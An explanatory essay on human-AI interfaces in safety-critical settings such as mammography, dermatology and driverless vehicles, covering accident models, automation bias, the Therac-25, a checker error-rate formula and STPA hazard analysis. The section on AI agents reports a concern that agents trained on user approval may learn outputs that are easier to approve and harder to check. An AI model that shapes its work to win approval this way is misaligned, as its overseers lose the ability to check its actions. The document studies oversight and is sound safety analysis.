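# Human-AI Interfaces in Safety-Critical Engineering: AI as a Socio-Technical System

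## People, AI components and what software assurance checks

In safety-critical work, such as reading cancer scans or driving, an error can kill or injure someone. AI components now do part of both jobs, while people read the components' output, monitor them, correct them or take over from them. Engineers who study human-AI interfaces examine this interaction, especially accidents that arise from it while the software does what its designers specified.

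In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a model that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). The manufacturer has tested it on 10,000 mammograms from other hospitals, 100 of them from women with a tumour. The model marked 90 of those 100, meeting the target in its specification. One afternoon at the hospital, the model misses a tumour and leaves the image unmarked. A radiologist reads every image to catch what the model misses. But this radiologist is near the end of a long list, the screen shows the model's result before the image, and the model has been right about unmarked images all week. The radiologist signs the scan off as normal. A year later the cancer has spread, and the patient dies.

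The patient's death is a *loss*, an outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept. A *hazard* is an earlier state of the whole system that leads to a loss under some surrounding conditions. In this case, the hazard is that a woman with a tumour has gone home with a normal result on file. If another doctor happens to order a scan the next month, the hazard passes and no loss follows. Engineers focus on the hazard because they can design against a state of the system, but not against bad luck. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, explains that they can either remove the hazardous state or add controls that bring the system back from it.

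The *human-AI interface* is everything through which a person and an AI component exchange information and control. It includes the hospital's screen, the order in which results appear, the radiologist's training and the rule on who may overrule the model. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, defines the user interface about as broadly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. Its definition covers labelling, training and alarm logic as well as displays and controls.

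A *socio-technical system* is the people, organisation, procedures and technology that together do a job, analysed as a unit. CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from the UK's professional body for ergonomics, adds the physical workplace and the informal rules that staff follow. In the invented case, nothing in that system broke. The model missed one tumour in ten, as its specification allowed, and the radiologist worked as the department had arranged.

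### Four roles beside an AI component

The radiologist in the example is a *user of advice*, someone who receives a finding from the component and then decides. In breast screening, as CIEHF describes it, the device and the clinician both look for cancers, and the clinician decides whether to agree with the device's marks. A driver with a blind spot warning is also a user of advice, because the warning adds information while the driver continues to drive.

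A *supervisor* watches a component that acts by itself and steps in when it errs. A driver does this when lane centring steers the car while adaptive cruise control keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" also needs constant human supervision, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the driverless vehicle industry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. For healthcare, CIEHF's white paper considers an intensive care infusion pump that adjusts its own settings to the patient's physiology while a nurse oversees it. Because the nurse no longer sets the rate, CIEHF asks how clinicians will be able to tell whether the pump is working correctly.

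A *fallback* is a person who may attend to something else until the component stops or asks for help, and then has to take over. The standard example is the driver of a car with a traffic jam feature, which drives in slow traffic and can call the driver back. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* gives the engineers' term for this person, "fallback-ready user". CIEHF recounts a medical example from a study by Google Health researchers. Eye clinics in Thailand adopted a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. The model had matched specialists in an earlier study on stored images, but in the clinics it rejected many photographs as too poor to grade, including some that human readers could have graded. The work fell to staff, who retook photographs several times. Queues grew, and patients went to specialists they did not need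 to see. The model's accuracy figure did not show who would do the work when the model rejected a photograph.

A *remote helper* works from another location and responds when the component requests help. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, describes this arrangement in *Advice, not control* (2026). Its helpers answer a car's request for information, and the driving system may use or reject the answer. They do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. About 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 cars. Measuring their workload would also require knowing how often the cars request help, which all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose.

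Medicine so far has only a loose counterpart to the Waymo helper. CIEHF raises the prospect of nurses managing autonomous pumps away from the bedside. A nurse who answered a pump's query remotely would be doing the helper's job, and would likewise depend on which questions and information the device presented.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how such an exchange can go wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then asked a remote helper in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has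 not yet determined the cause. The car had correctly stopped before it asked, and the wrong information came from the person. The system was free to reject the helper's advice, but that did not prevent the outcome.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Road transport has a settled vocabulary for dividing the work between people and automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the features assist the driver, and the person in the driver's seat is always driving, even with their feet off the pedals. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the levels, states, "You must constantly supervise these support features." From Level 3 upwards, the system drives while it is engaged.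 A Level 3 system can still require the person to take over. A Level 4 system never does so within the area and conditions it was designed for, and it must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Driverless taxis operate at Level 4. Level 5 has no limits on area or conditions.

The levels describe the role that a design expects a person to play, whatever the person actually does. In the standard's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The label "Level 2" therefore does not show that anyone is performing the duties it assigns. The level also applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. A car can operate at several levels in a single trip, and its driver has to know which one currently applies.

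The closest medical counterpart to driverless operation is a device that makes the decision itself. CIEHF gives the example of IDx-DR, an American system that screens for diabetic retinopathy. General practitioners can refer patients on its positive findings without interpreting the retinal photographs. People are still part of the system, because someone takes the photograph and the practitioner acts on the result.

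### What software assurance measures

*Software-only assurance* is evidence of safety that covers the model and its code but not how people use them. Within assurance, engineers distinguish verification, which checks the product against its written specification, from validation, which checks it against its purpose.

A product can meet its specification and still fail at its purpose. Kroll and colleagues cite a well-known model that chose which patients should receive extra care. Its developers used the cost of past treatment as a proxy for how ill a patient was. Black patients in the United States had cost less to treat for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Such a model can predict cost accurately, as specified, and still misjudge who needs extra care.

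Most of the evidence for a diagnostic model consists of accuracy measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the model flags, which in the invented test is 90 of 100 tumours, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. If specificity is 95%, the model leaves 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy mammograms unflagged and wrongly flags the other 495.

The model marks 585 images, of which only 90, about 15%, contain a tumour. It leaves 9,415 unmarked, and 10 of those contain a tumour, roughly one in 940. A radiologist who reads 80 unmarked images a day would see one of these missed tumours about every twelve working days. Long runs of correctly unmarked images give the radiologist little reason to look closely, and they encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of looking for other evidence.

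Both measures depend on a threshold. The model gives each image a score, and the manufacturer or the hospital decides how high a score must be before a mark appears. A lower threshold catches more tumours and raises more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with a tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. But a hospital runs the model at one threshold, so two hospitals with the same model and the same AUC can show their radiologists very different numbers of marks. Where users can change the threshold, the FDA draft says the labelling should explain how they can tell which one is in use.

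*Robustness tests* repeat the measurement on altered inputs, such as blurred images, scans from another machine or, for a car's cameras, simulated fog. They show whether performance holds up under the changes the testers thought of.

Without these tests, a hospital would not know whether the model can tell a tumour from healthy tissue, and no interface can make up for a model that cannot. Kroll and colleagues accept that such results are necessary, but they argue that accuracy and robustness are properties of a component and do not on their own make the system around it safe.

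The tests do not specify who sees the output, such as a specialist or a trainee on a night shift. They also do not specify when it appears, although a mark shown before the radiologist has formed a view serves a different purpose from one shown afterwards. They omit workload, since a test set has no queue. They also omit the radiologist's power to reject the output. A radiologist who must justify every disagreement with the model in writing has less of that power, in practice, than one who can dismiss a mark with a click.

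One can object that validation, done properly, already covers these questions. The FDA draft supports this objection, since it defines validation to include the device "as utilized by users" and distinguishes two tests. A standalone test checks whether the model's output matches the expected output. A test of the human-AI team measures whether the intended user does at least as well with the device as without it. In medical imaging, this second test is a *reader study*, in which clinicians read images both with and without the aid. Under the draft, the balance between the two tests depends on the intended use, with more weight on the team test where a clinician makes the final decision. The guidance is not yet final, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made completing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

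Public evidence for cleared devices is thin. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the agency cleared between 1995 and 2023. Only 368 of them had any reported study components, and six of those had a randomised trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that only three devices had such testing. For most devices, therefore, nobody has publicly shown what the device does to patients once clinicians use it. Devices outside the randomised-trial and patient-outcome counts may still have had more than software-only assurance, such as a reader study.

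### What learned components change

Interfaces caused trouble long before AI, and much of the problem is common to all automation. Machine learning makes it harder in three ways.

In ordinary software, an engineer writes the rules. If an infusion pump must stop when it detects air in the line, a reviewer can find the instruction in the code and compare it with the requirement. Developers of a learned model that recognises tumours supply labelled examples instead of writing down what a tumour looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. The examples largely serve as the specification, so their gaps and errors carry over into the product, as happened with the treatment costs in the model that allocated care.

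The resulting errors are hard to foresee. The FDA draft mentions pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, that include a ruler. If the ruler appears mostly beside diseased skin, a model can learn to detect the ruler instead of the disease. If the test images come from the same source, the model will pass its test by detecting the ruler. Finding an error also doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, and resumed in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed stretch of US 101, and California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo said that the encounters on that road caused no injuries or collisions. The case is evidence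 that such errors can persist after a fix, but it is weaker evidence about where they come from, because the state's statement gives no technical cause.

A model's performance can also change when it is used outside the setting where its makers measured it, because scanners, patients and working practices differ between hospitals and change over time. CIEHF cites an independent check of a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was significantly less accurate than its internal validation had indicated, and it produced many false alerts. Staff who judged the model by its published figures would have trusted it too much.

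When developers cannot list an AI component's errors in advance, an obvious safeguard is to have a person monitor it and catch the ones they did not foresee. The system's safety then depends on how well that person catches errors without a full list of what to look for.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that hazards arise in the human-AI interface and that software-only assurance misses them. This could be wrong. Testing the software would be nearly enough if people reliably caught a component's errors, or if the component's accuracy alone determined how well the person and component performed together.

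Five kinds of evidence are relevant here, and they differ in strength. Published hazard analyses show what could go wrong in a design, but not how often it does. Controlled experiments can isolate how an AI's advice affects the people who receive it, though usually in conditions unlike those of real work. Accident investigations examine real losses in detail, but only in cases that ended badly. Trials and incident reports from clinics come closest to ordinary use, but the trials are few, and the reports depend on someone noticing an incident and writing it down. The rules and assurance standards that regulators set are weaker evidence, showing what regulators think manufacturers must prove.

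## Why sound components can still produce accidents

Engineers were studying accidents in which no part had broken long before AI components existed. In one English chemical plant, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of the water that cooled it. The computer was programmed to respond to a fault anywhere in the plant by sounding an alarm and leaving every control unchanged. Catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at that low rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. Leveson (2004) points out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that every component, including the software, worked as specified.

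### Event chains, system accidents and Swiss cheese

Older methods of accident analysis trace a chain of events, usually starting with a broken component or a human mistake. Engineers then try to break the chain with a stronger part, a spare or a stricter procedure. Leveson objects that the cause depends on which events the investigator picks. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart identified it by the letter R, so a pilot typed R into the navigation computer. The computer used R for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for that keystroke, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, the mismatch between chart and computer, the airline's training, and the lack of a world standard for navigation databases. Any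 of them would complete the chain, but an investigator who stopped at the pilot would leave the mismatch in place for the next crew.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, gave the name *system accident* to an unexpected interaction of several faults. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) traces such accidents to two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. The English reactor had both. Gearbox oil had no connection with cooling water except through a rule in the software, and the reaction did not pause while somebody worked that out. (Perrow had several small failures in mind. Leveson also applies the term to cases like this one, where nothing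 failed.)

Perrow concluded that some accidents are inevitable in such systems, and that extra safety devices can increase the danger by adding interactions. Leveson gives an example of added danger from NASA, which flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software so that one could cover for errors in the other. Every software problem in the tests came from the program that managed the two versions, while the control software, which was simpler, worked perfectly.

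Hospitals and airlines more often use the *Swiss cheese model*, which the psychologist James Reason published in 1990. Each slice represents a defence against accidents, and the holes are weaknesses that shift and change size. An accident occurs when holes in all the slices line up for a moment. Holes come from active failures, such as a nurse picking up the wrong drug, and from latent failures, such as a pharmacy storing similar packages side by side.

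The Swiss cheese model is easy to misapply to a person who checks an AI. Suppose that in the invented breast clinic, the radiologist working alone would miss 20 tumours in 100, and the AI misses 10. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 2 tumours in 100. But the radiologist sees the AI's result before the image, and a radiologist who accepted every unmarked image would miss all 10 tumours that the AI missed. The true figure depends on how much the AI's result affects the radiologist's reading, which a picture of separate slices leaves out.

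Kroll and colleagues similarly criticise Reason's Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random when they follow from the structure of the system. The 1984 Bhopal gas disaster supports this criticism. Leveson recounts that the plant's owners had turned off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff to save money, so several defences weakened together. In fairness to Reason, a budget cut is the sort of latent failure that can open holes in many slices at once. The criticism is strongest when an engineer multiplies the failure rates of separate defences and reports the tiny product as the risk.

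### Safety as control and feedback

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a different model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as an *emergent* property, which arises from how parts interact and can't be found by examining a single part. An engineer can establish that a valve is reliable, meaning that it will probably meet its specification for a given time under given conditions, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

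In STAMP, people and machines keep a system safe by enforcing constraints on its behaviour. A constraint might be that a reactor's pressure never exceeds a certain value, or that no woman with a visible tumour leaves the breast clinic with a normal result. A *controller*, human or automatic, enforces the constraint by sending commands to the process it controls and receiving feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback to update its *process model*, a representation of the process's current state, and chooses commands based on that model. Accidents often happen when the model is wrong, which can result from poor training or from missing, false or late feedback.

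The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how sound components can still produce an accident. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that they and the plant's designers believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The operators saw alarms and pressure swings and took them for a normal start-up. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Adding heat was reasonable given what they believed, so they did. An automatic device then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, and this trapped the gas.

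The same analysis applies to the radiologist, who controls which result each woman receives. The image and the model's marks are the feedback. A missing mark shifts the radiologist's process model towards "healthy". If that is wrong, the radiologist finds out a year later or never, and so has almost no chance to learn how often unmarked images hide a tumour. STAMP also covers the levels above, where managers control the length of the reading list and regulators control what the manufacturer must show. Both need feedback from below to do this well.

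Perrow's warning about added safety devices also applies to STAMP, which usually recommends adding or repairing a control. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson's answer, which is that an added control helps when engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep the two consistent, but does harm when they add it as an afterthought and let the two diverge. A redesign that removes the hazard is best because it reduces both risk and complexity.

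### Can these theories predict anything?

A sceptic can object that these explanations rely on hindsight, which lets an analyst find a missing constraint behind almost any loss. Perrow's theory predicts accidents in a class of systems, but not which system will have one or when. STAMP gives no probabilities, because Leveson thinks nobody can know them for complex systems, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many tumours its staff will miss.

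STAMP can give engineers a list of specific ways a design could go wrong. They produce the list with STPA, a hazard analysis that works from losses through a control structure to unsafe control actions and their causes. STPA should be judged by whether it identifies accidents before they happen, and Leveson reports one such trial at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team examined its carbon dioxide removal system with HAZOP, an established method in which engineers consider deviations such as "no flow". The team recommended 436 actions but did not notice that a valve supplying sealing gas had to close when another unit shut down. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, then applied STPA using only information from before the opening. It identified the problem with less than half the people and in less than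 half the time.

This is evidence that STPA can find a particular hazard in advance, but it comes from a single plant and was reported by the method's inventor. The choice of plant also favoured STPA, because HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire there. Leveson does not report how many of the STPA team's other warnings would have mattered, and she agrees that very few scientific comparisons exist. The prediction objection is therefore partly right, because nobody has shown how reliably STPA finds hazards in advance across many systems.

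### The Therac-25

The best-known case of misplaced confidence in software is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to the textbook *Safeware*, describes how it worked. The machine could treat shallow tissue with electrons or deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, with a metal target and a filter in its path. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment, and if the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could kill the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the manufacturer relied on software for much of that protection in the Therac-25.

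In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray where the prescription called for electrons. She noticed, corrected the entry and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. The actual dose was so large that it had overwhelmed the sensors, which gave a low reading. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, and she pressed the key to proceed. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she did not know that the patient was already in pain. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180. The patient died five months after the accident.

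The manufacturer's safety analysis left out programming errors. It assigned the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, with no justification. *Medical Devices* describes the software as highly reliable because it had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone. The manufacturer took that record as proof of safety. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had understood from her training that an overdose was virtually impossible.

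The Therac-25's software contained coding errors, so the machine is not strictly an example of sound components. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, call such errors unusual in computer-related accidents, most of which start with a wrong or incomplete specification. They also call the user interface "a side issue", which counts against blaming the accidents on a badly designed screen. Their examples concern data entry, but the false dose reading, the unexplained message and the training were also part of the interface between operators and the machine.

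Comparing the Therac-25 with the Therac-20 gives better evidence for the system view. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that figured in the Tyler deaths, but it injured nobody because its interlocks stopped the beam. Inspecting the code alone therefore could not have shown how dangerous the error was.

### Benchmarks and audits as evidence of safety

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers are repeating the Therac-25 manufacturer's mistake. Developers run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or images, and treat a good score for bias, toxicity or alignment as if it showed safety. But such a score is evidence of reliability, which is how often a model meets a criterion under test conditions. They also class filters, guard models and *red teaming* (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) as component-level measures. They are more critical of audits and documentation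 that look only at the model, which they call "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They argue that researchers have hardly studied whether such documents make anyone safer, and that passing an audit means little if managers can release a product that fails one.

Greater accuracy can even increase harm. For example, a surveillance system that identifies people more accurately may do more damage to those it monitors. Good results in one setting can also mislead in another, as when Boeing cited a subsystem's record in a military tanker to support using it in the 737 MAX.

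They also object to how organisations use people to close the gap. A hospital that adopts a chatbot may assign a nurse to check its advice. If the chatbot recommends a drug that the patient must not take and the nurse misses the error, the nurse gets the blame, perhaps without having had the time or information to catch it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

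The logic of this argument is hard to dispute, since a score measured on a model cannot contain facts about the people who will use it. The historical evidence is weaker because Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons from disasters. Plenty of organisations must have rushed their work and ignored bad news without a disaster, but the evidence leaves them out. The argument also applies much less to a reader study than to a standalone accuracy test.

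Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP for AI with reservations. Engineers built STAMP for systems with written rules, and nobody yet knows whether it needs changes for models that learn from examples. A STAMP analysis covers only what the analyst chose to include. A company could treat a completed analysis as a certificate of safety, as it now treats a benchmark score.

### What supervision does to a person

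A person who monitors an AI component is part of its safety controls, but monitoring can make that person worse at the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) attributes this to how designers divide the work. They automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

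Operators who take over from automation need skills that monitoring does not exercise. In studies of chemical plants, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while novices made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over, just when the plant is behaving strangely. Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

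Learning the current state of a system takes time. Operators who ran plants manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who must take over from a traffic jam feature has no such time to prepare.

Monitoring automation is difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not attend effectively to a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no obvious way to tell which of them is right when they disagree. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible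 task".

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument from process control, and it doesn't measure how often supervisors fail. Parts of it apply better to AI than others. The half-hour limit on attention fits a nurse beside a self-adjusting pump, or a driver using lane centring, better than a radiologist who actively searches each image. Airline flying became several times safer in the decades after 1983 while cockpits grew more automated, so automation can weaken a skill and still reduce accidents overall. Bainbridge warned that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training, but did not recommend giving up automation.

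The returning operator lacks what human factors researchers now call *situation awareness*. In Mica Endsley's standard account, this means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. People lose it when they are *out of the loop*, meaning that automation makes the decisions and they only watch. A driver who looks up from a phone may see brake lights ahead but not know whether their own car has begun to slow or whether the gap will be enough.

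A related problem is *mode confusion*, in which a person believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Suppose lane centring switches off before a sharp bend while adaptive cruise control stays on. The car keeps its speed, which feels like normal assisted driving, and the only sign of the change is a small icon. A driver who misses the icon waits for the car to steer. In STAMP's terms, the driver may have an accurate process model of the road but an incorrect one of the automation. This confusion is a risk when a car can operate at several SAE levels in one trip.

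### Relying too much and too little

People can also make mistakes by not using automation when it would help. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls this *disuse* and distinguishes it from *misuse*, which is relying on automation too much. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. The paper also describes *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how that affects the people who work with the automation.

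A single component can encourage both misuse and disuse. In the invented clinic, most of the model's marks were false alarms, while almost every unmarked image was clear. A radiologist who learns from experience will come to doubt the marks and trust their absence. Both attitudes are reasonable on average, but doubting the marks leads to dismissing a true one, and trusting their absence leads to the missed tumour in the example.

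In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, like the radiologist who signs off an unmarked image. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when the radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the model marked a shadow that looked harmless. The bias lies in failing to look at or weigh other available evidence. Following a machine that is usually right isn't a bias in itself and is often sensible.

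*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that designers should aim for *calibrated* trust, which matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. The paper also describes the *resolution* of trust, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the automation's ability. A radiologist who knows that a model is right 95% of the time has well-calibrated trust but does not know which images are in the other 5%. The overall accuracy figure does not show where the model is weak, for example on dense breast tissue or scans from an older machine, and the radiologist needs to know this to catch errors.

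### AI agents and the skills of their overseers

Bainbridge's operators watched one process. An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, and its user may have to approve some of those steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this kind of supervision gradually weakens the abilities it depends on.

They describe several ways this happens. The user has to get a job done while also policing the agent, and the two aims compete. The agent generates plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will follow its stated plan. Beginners may never acquire the expertise that checking requires.

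Mitchell and colleagues also see a danger in training agents with user approval as the sign of good work. Tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly would reward smooth writing, so later versions of the agent may become easier to approve and harder to check.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a plan is under way. They accept that better explanations would help, but not that they would solve the problem. Reading an explanation critically takes the same attention and expertise that heavy use erodes, and an explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

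The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is still early. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without new measurements, and it describes the training loop as "potential". It relies on programmers' own reports, studies of chatbot users, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help. None of these shows how much a clinician's or a driver's ability to catch errors declines.

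Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing oversight by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. Bainbridge considered a similar idea in 1983 and advised against it. Artificially raising the failure rate would keep operators alert but also teach them to distrust the system.

### The error rate of a person checking an AI

Whether a human check reduces errors depends partly on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *r* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overrides.

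The final answer can be wrong in two ways. Either the AI errs, with probability 1 − *a*, and the person fails to correct it, with probability 1 − *r*. Or the AI is right, with probability *a*, and the person overrides it, with probability *o*. Both cannot happen in the same case, so the probabilities add up:

error rate of the pair = (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + *a* · *o*

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a person corrects 35% of its errors and overrides 2% of its correct outputs. These values are illustrative, though experiments have measured such rates. In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 500 errors. The person corrects 175 of them, leaving 325, but adds 190 new errors by overriding correct outputs. Together they make 515 errors, a rate of 5.15%, compared with 5% for the AI alone.

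The check helps only if the person removes more errors than they add, that is, if (1 − *a*) · *r* is greater than *a* · *o*. With the other values unchanged, the person in this example would have to catch more than 38% of the AI's errors. As the AI improves, it leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil:

| AI accuracy | AI alone errs | AI and checker err (*r* = 0.35, *o* = 0.02) |
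|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 95% | 5% | 5.15% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.63% |

If an AI were 99% accurate, a person who caught every error but wrongly overrode 2% of the correct outputs would introduce about twice as many errors as they removed.

The formula counts all errors as equal, but in medicine they rarely are. Suppose all 175 corrections caught missed tumours, and the 190 overrides only sent healthy women for a second scan. Most hospitals would choose the pair, despite its higher error rate. The check is worthwhile here if the errors it removes are, on average, more than about 1.09 times as harmful as the errors it adds.

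The formula also treats *r* and *o* as fixed. In practice they change with workload and case difficulty, and they tend to move together, since a more suspicious checker catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. Bainbridge's argument implies that *r* may fall as *a* rises, because errors become too rare to hold anyone's attention. The formula also ignores the time checking takes and does not show how well the person would do without the AI, which a hospital would want to know before buying it.

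It does help with another objection to the system view, that better components plainly prevent accidents. With *r* and *o* as above, each percentage point of extra accuracy removes about 0.63 points of error from the pair. Even if the improvement from 95% to 99% made the person so complacent that they caught no errors, the pair would err in only 2.98% of cases, down from 5.15%. On these figures, complacency cancels a small part of the gain. Leveson accepts that many losses still result from component failures, and STAMP includes them among the things a system must control.

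But *a* measures only whether each output is right by the test's standard. A better model does not change the order of results on the screen or the length of the radiologist's list. The English reactor had no component error to reduce. A more reliable computer would have held the cooling water at the same low rate, because its specification required that.

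## STPA step by step on an AI that assists diagnosis

Engineers doing a hazard analysis before the English reactor opened might have asked what would happen if the computer froze the controls just after catalyst was added. STPA is a procedure for producing such questions, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is its standard guide. The method has four steps, and each entry in the analysis refers back to the entries it came from, so a reader can trace a design requirement for a screen to the death or injury it is meant to prevent.

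*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that classifies a medical image and leaves the decision to a clinician. An explanation module shows what in the image influenced the result. The analysis covers only the exchange between clinician and software, and excludes data quality, algorithm failures and the imaging equipment.

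They tested part of their design on images of moles, so this example is set in a skin clinic. A dermatologist assesses a magnified photograph of a mole that is an early melanoma. The AI labels it benign and reports high confidence.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

The analyst asks everyone with a stake in the system what they value and defines a loss for each answer. Hagiwara and colleagues chose four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment decisions, loss of the clinician's trust in the software, and inaccurate or unreliable diagnoses.

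The next step is to identify hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions, and that the designers can control and always want to prevent. The Handbook's example for radiotherapy is a patient receiving a dose that is wrong in amount, location or timing. This wording does not specify whether a technician, a program or a broken part caused the error.

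Hagiwara and colleagues list five hazards:

- The clinician relies too heavily on the software (automation bias).
- The clinician is biased against the algorithm's advice (algorithm aversion).
- The software gives inconsistent or unclear explanations.
- Communication between the clinician and the software breaks down.
- The clinician's understanding does not match the software's output.

Most of these are causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves, by the Handbook's definition. Leveson and Thomas give "operator is distracted" as an example of a cause that analysts wrongly record as a hazard, and "clinician relies too heavily" has the same form. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, excludes any hazard that contains an individual controller's decision. Its example of a healthcare hazard is that patients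 receive less than the acceptable standard of care.

For the skin clinic, a correctly stated hazard would be "a patient with melanoma has a benign diagnosis on file." Over-reliance on the AI could lead to this, but so could a careful dermatologist's mistake or a result filed under the wrong name. An analyst who starts from over-reliance has little reason to look for the other two causes.

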